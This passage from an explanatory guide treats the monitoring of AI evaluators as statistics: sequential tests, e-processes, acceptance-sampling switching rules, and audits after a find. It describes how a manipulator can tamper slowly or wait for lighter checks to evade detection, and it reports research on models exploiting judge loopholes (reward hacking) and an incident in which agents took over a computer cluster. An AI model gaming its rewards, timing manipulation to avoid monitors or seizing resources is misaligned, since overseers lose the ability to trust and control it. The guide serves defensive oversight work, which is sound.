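The test stops at the 30th check. Five disagreements in a row at the start would have stopped it at the fifth check, and 25 agreements in a row would have cleared the evaluator. By Wald's approximation, the test averages about 60 checks if the evaluator is compromised and 72 if it is honest, while a fixed-size sample needs about 130. An unlucky run can take more than 130.

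### Evidence that allows for constant looking

Wald's test ends with a decision, but an operator who monitors an evaluator for years has no natural stopping point. Repeating an ordinary test doesn't work because each repetition raises the chance of a false alarm. An operator who runs a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points has nearly a one in five chance of at least one false alarm.

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reviews measures of evidence called e-processes, which avoid this problem. It compares an e-process to the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each check that the evaluator is compromised, at odds that would be fair if the evaluator were honest. If it is honest, no betting strategy has more than a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. An operator who raises an alarm only at $20 can therefore review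 the evidence after every check, and stop or continue for any reason, without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. Wald's score works this way if the operator ignores the lower limit and raises an alarm at 20. The intervals that Gao and colleagues use to estimate averages also remain valid whenever the operator looks at them.

A long clean record makes such a score slow to react. After 1,000 checks of an honest evaluator, the score in the example would typically be so close to zero that, if the evaluator were compromised then, the score would take about 900 more checks to reach 20. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) deals with this by adding up the scores that would have resulted from starting at each earlier check. If the alarm threshold is *A*, an honest evaluator causes a false alarm after at least *A* checks on average, and the chance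 of one within the first *m* checks is at most *m*/*A*. With a threshold of 10,000 and 100 checks a week, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 weeks. A jump in disagreement from 10% to 20% would set off the alarm after roughly 200 checks, or two weeks.

A manipulator can respond by tampering just slowly enough to avoid the alarm. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves a limit on the damage for a similar alarm that monitors the outcome of every task. The number of harmful events above the normal level that can occur before the alarm goes off grows at most with the square root of the run's planned length, so a run four times as long at most doubles the limit. Many more can occur before the alarm goes off when people check only a small random share of verdicts.

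Spot-checks cannot detect a problem confined to verdicts that nobody samples. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulates a company that releases some software changes on the strength of test scores and tries others on users first. When the link between scores and real results shifted only among changes released without a trial, monitoring the trials detected the shift in 1.7% of runs. The remedy the paper analyses is random audits of changes that would otherwise skip the trial.

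### How factories change the amount of checking

Acceptance sampling has simpler rules for adjusting inspection based on past results. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, an inspector following the international standard moves from normal to tightened inspection when two of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, and returns to normal after five consecutive lots pass. The inspector can move to reduced inspection after a good enough record, but a single failed lot ends reduced inspection.

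US rules for inspecting food containers work much the same way. eCFR's *Standards for Condition of Food Containers* requires ten accepted lots within six months, with few defects overall, before reduced inspection can start. A failed lot or irregular production can end it. The table uses the sample sizes for lots of up to 6,000 containers and the limits for critical defects, the most serious kind. The last column shows what would happen if an operator applied the same plans to 6,000 verdicts, 60 of them manipulated, and the checkers made no mistakes.

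| Inspection | Sample | Critical defects allowed | Chance of rejecting the lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened | 168 | 0 | 82% |
| Normal | 84 | 0 | 57% |
| Reduced | 29 | 1 | 3% |

Reduced inspection is almost useless against manipulation here. The smaller sample has only a 25% chance of including a manipulated verdict, and even if it does, the plan allows one.

Skip-lot inspection saves more work by leaving some lots unchecked. Under the food rules, inspectors check half of the lots after ten consecutive passes and a quarter after ten more. After one failure, they go back to checking every lot. They must choose the lots at random, for instance by tossing a coin, and may not take every other one. ISO added a skip-lot procedure to its own standard in the 2026 edition, also with random selection.

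### A manipulator who waits for lighter checks

All these rules reduce checking after a good record, so a manipulator can build one up first. Under the food rules, inspectors would check only one lot in four after 20 clean lots. A lot with 1% manipulated verdicts would then have about a 14% chance of rejection, down from 57%.

Dodge's continuous sampling plan of 1943 shows how much this can matter. It applies to items on a production line that never form separate lots. Inspectors check every item until they have seen *i* good ones in a row, then check only a random fraction *f*. As soon as they find a defect, they go back to checking everything. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the average share of items checked when a steady share *p* are defective:

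*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ)

With *i* = 100 and *f* = 5%, people check about 90% of verdicts when 5% are manipulated, 13% when 1% are, and 5.5% when 0.1% are. Checking therefore rises sharply when manipulation is frequent but hardly at all when it is rare. If people correct the manipulated verdicts they find, those that remain make up at most about 1.5% of the output at any steady rate of manipulation.

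That limit doesn't hold if the manipulator can tell when the lighter checks begin. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan guarantees a different limit when quality varies. Hryniewicz gives this limit as (1/*f* − 1)/(1/*f* + *i*) and credits White with the image of an all-knowing "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. The demon leaves 100 verdicts alone, then manipulates every verdict until a check catches one. On average, 19 false verdicts get through before the 20th is caught, so 19 of the 120 verdicts in each cycle, or 16%, are false. Getting this down to 1% would require 1,880 clean verdicts in a row before each return to light checking.

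The US Department of Agriculture limits how far a good record can offset later defects. In one plan from USDA's *Cumulative Sum Sampling Plan (CUSUM) Attributes Standards Only* (2017), inspectors take 25 items at a time, add the number of major defects to a running score and subtract four. If the score goes above three, that portion of production fails. If it falls below zero, they reset it to zero. Because of the reset, no sample with more than seven major defects can pass, however good the record. Ten perfect samples would otherwise earn the producer credit for 40 later defects.

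An operator can set a minimum audit rate based on the stakes alone and raise the rate above it when results are bad. The minimum stays the same however good the results are.

### What counts as one lot

A clean sample is evidence only about the lot it came from. For an AI evaluator, a lot consists of verdicts from one version of the model, using the same instructions, scoring criteria and pass mark, on items from the same source. Changing any of these starts a new lot.

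*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) gives an example of old evidence becoming unreliable after a change of model, even without tampering. It studies a question-answering system whose settings are meant to keep its miss rate at 10% or less. When a smaller model replaced the original, the miss rate rose to 16.4% with settings based on the old model's scores, compared with 9.9% with settings based on fresh data.

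If 3,000 clean checks showed that less than 0.1% of the old model's verdicts were manipulated, that limit doesn't carry over to the new model. The first 100 clean checks after the change show only that the new model's rate is below 3%. The operator should spread the new checks over the entire lot of verdicts, because a manipulator might wait until an intensive first week of checking is over.

Defining lots too narrowly adds many checks. If an operator treats each of ten topics as a separate lot and wants a 95% chance of detecting 1% manipulation in each, it needs about 3,000 human checks instead of 299. Treating topics separately is reasonable if someone could target one of them, but starting a new lot for every trivial software update is not. A company that rents a model may not hear about updates, so it should run seed items regularly and treat an unexplained change in the results as the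 start of a new lot.

### Why a rare loophole can spread during training

Prevalence can also grow when the evaluator stays the same. If an AI judge wrongly accepts a worthless answer from a model in training, similar answers become more common and earn more false rewards.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether it is possible to predict which loophole a model will exploit first. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with an AI judge as the only source of reward. Before training, they listed 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept, and measured how often the model produced each kind and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of these two rates exposure, which is the rate at which the loophole would earn rewards at the start of training.

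A loophole counted as exploited once the share of test answers that used it successfully had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first loophole exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Predictions based on the judge's acceptance rate alone were correct in only six of the 12. In ten further runs with predictions recorded beforehand, those based on exposure were correct in nine. The judge's overall accuracy did not indicate whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the more accurate one was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems and the other in one.

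The loopholes started small, and in the main runs the lowest exposure of any exploited loophole was 1.92 false rewards per training step of 256 answers, or 0.75%. Each exploited loophole had received between 234 and 804 false rewards from the judge before it counted as exploited. Randomly checking 1% of accepted answers would therefore have had at least a 90% chance of catching a given loophole in time, if people checked immediately. But a run took under five hours on average, so checks the next morning would have come too late. An operator in this position has to pause training at intervals until people finish checking.

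All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which fits the earlier evidence for directing checks to problems with few passes.

The predictions may not carry over to ordinary training. Lyu and colleagues used one small model and taught it the worthless answers first, because it almost never produced them on its own. Runs without that preparation showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Larger models might also find loopholes that no one has listed.

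The start of exploitation is harder to predict from initial rates alone. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied models learning to write code and found that the initial rate of cheating didn't determine when cheating became dominant, which also varied between repeated runs. Their simulator, which learns from a few smaller training runs, predicted the median starting point in new set-ups with an error of 11.3%. An operator could use such a forecast to schedule extra checks well before the expected start, while keeping the minimum checking rate throughout.

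### Confirming a find

When a checker suspects manipulation, the operator should first secure the original item, the verdict and the settings in use at the time. A second person then looks for the signs of tampering described earlier, such as hidden text or a record that differs from its protected copy. The food container rules have a similar safeguard for disputed inspections, requiring a different inspector and the next larger sample.

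If there is no trace, the operator's only evidence may be an unusual number of disagreements. If the operator thought beforehand that the chance of compromise was 1%, a score of 19 in Wald's test raises it to about 16%, though such a score is easy to misread as a 95% chance.

Whether a 16% chance of compromise justifies suspending the evaluator depends on the costs. Suppose having people do the evaluator's work for a week costs $10,000, and a week of undetected manipulation would do $200,000 of harm. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance of compromise is above 5%. If the harm would be only $20,000, the threshold is 50%, and the operator should run more checks first.

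### Finding the other cases

Finding one manipulated verdict is weak evidence of how many others exist. If reviewers check 500 of 10,000 verdicts at random and find one that was manipulated, the best estimate is 20 in total, but the result would also be consistent with about 90.

The operator can search for related cases by scanning every stored item for the same trace and having people check other verdicts for the same author, topic or period. In CSP-5, a variant of Dodge's plan, the inspector similarly checks one random item from each segment of the production line, then the whole segment if that item is defective. Another variant, CSP-2, keeps sampling at the same rate after an isolated defect. That saves work in a factory, where stray defects are normal, but it is the wrong response to a confirmed manipulation.

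The search should go back to the start of the lot, or to the change that allowed the manipulation, if the operator can date that change. The last clean check doesn't show when the manipulation began, because people could easily have missed earlier cases. Rechecking all 9,500 unchecked verdicts in the example, as factories do with a rejected lot, would take about 1,600 hours at ten minutes each. It would be quicker to check everything the search flags and then a fresh random sample of the rest. If a sample of 299 is clean, at most about 1% of the rest is manipulated. That may be good enough for a benchmark average, but not for a safety gate or for individual exam candidates.

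### Suspending the evaluator

How much to suspend depends on where the influence entered. If one person hid text in an essay, the exam board can withhold that person's results and scan the other essays while marking continues. If someone changed the evaluator's instructions or tampered with its training, every verdict in the lot is suspect, and people or a different evaluator should take over. A safety gate should block actions until a person has reviewed them.

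Industrial thresholds for stopping are much more lenient. The international standard discontinues sampling inspection after five lots fail under tightened inspection. USDA's inspectors stop grading against the intended grade after two consecutive failures. These rules allow for good production sometimes failing by chance, and an operator who only counts disagreements needs to make a similar allowance. An operator who confirms a manipulation doesn't need to wait for more, because a sound evaluator produces no manipulated verdicts.

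Besides triggering extra checking, false alarms can lead staff to dismiss a real one. Suppose a real compromise happens once every five years, and an operator tests each week's verdicts separately with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% chance of detecting a compromise. The operator will get about 2.6 false alarms a year, and only about one alarm in 15 will be real. Requiring two failures in a row reduces false alarms. By USDA's figures, an acceptable production line fails about 5% of the time, but fails twice in a row less than 1% of the time.

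An unconfirmed alarm should therefore trigger extra checks within a day, and only a confirmed find should trigger automatic suspension. The operator should write down beforehand who can order a suspension and on what evidence. In the OpenAI incident, the people on call advised against stopping a run after an early alert, three weeks before agents took over a cluster of computers.

Fixing the fault doesn't restore the evaluator's earlier record. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first loophole a model had exploited, the model exploited a different one only 10 to 20 training steps later than in the original run. A repaired evaluator starts a new lot, and the operator should check it at the higher rate until it has passed a full set of fresh checks. The food container rules likewise require tightened inspection when a producer resubmits a rejected lot.
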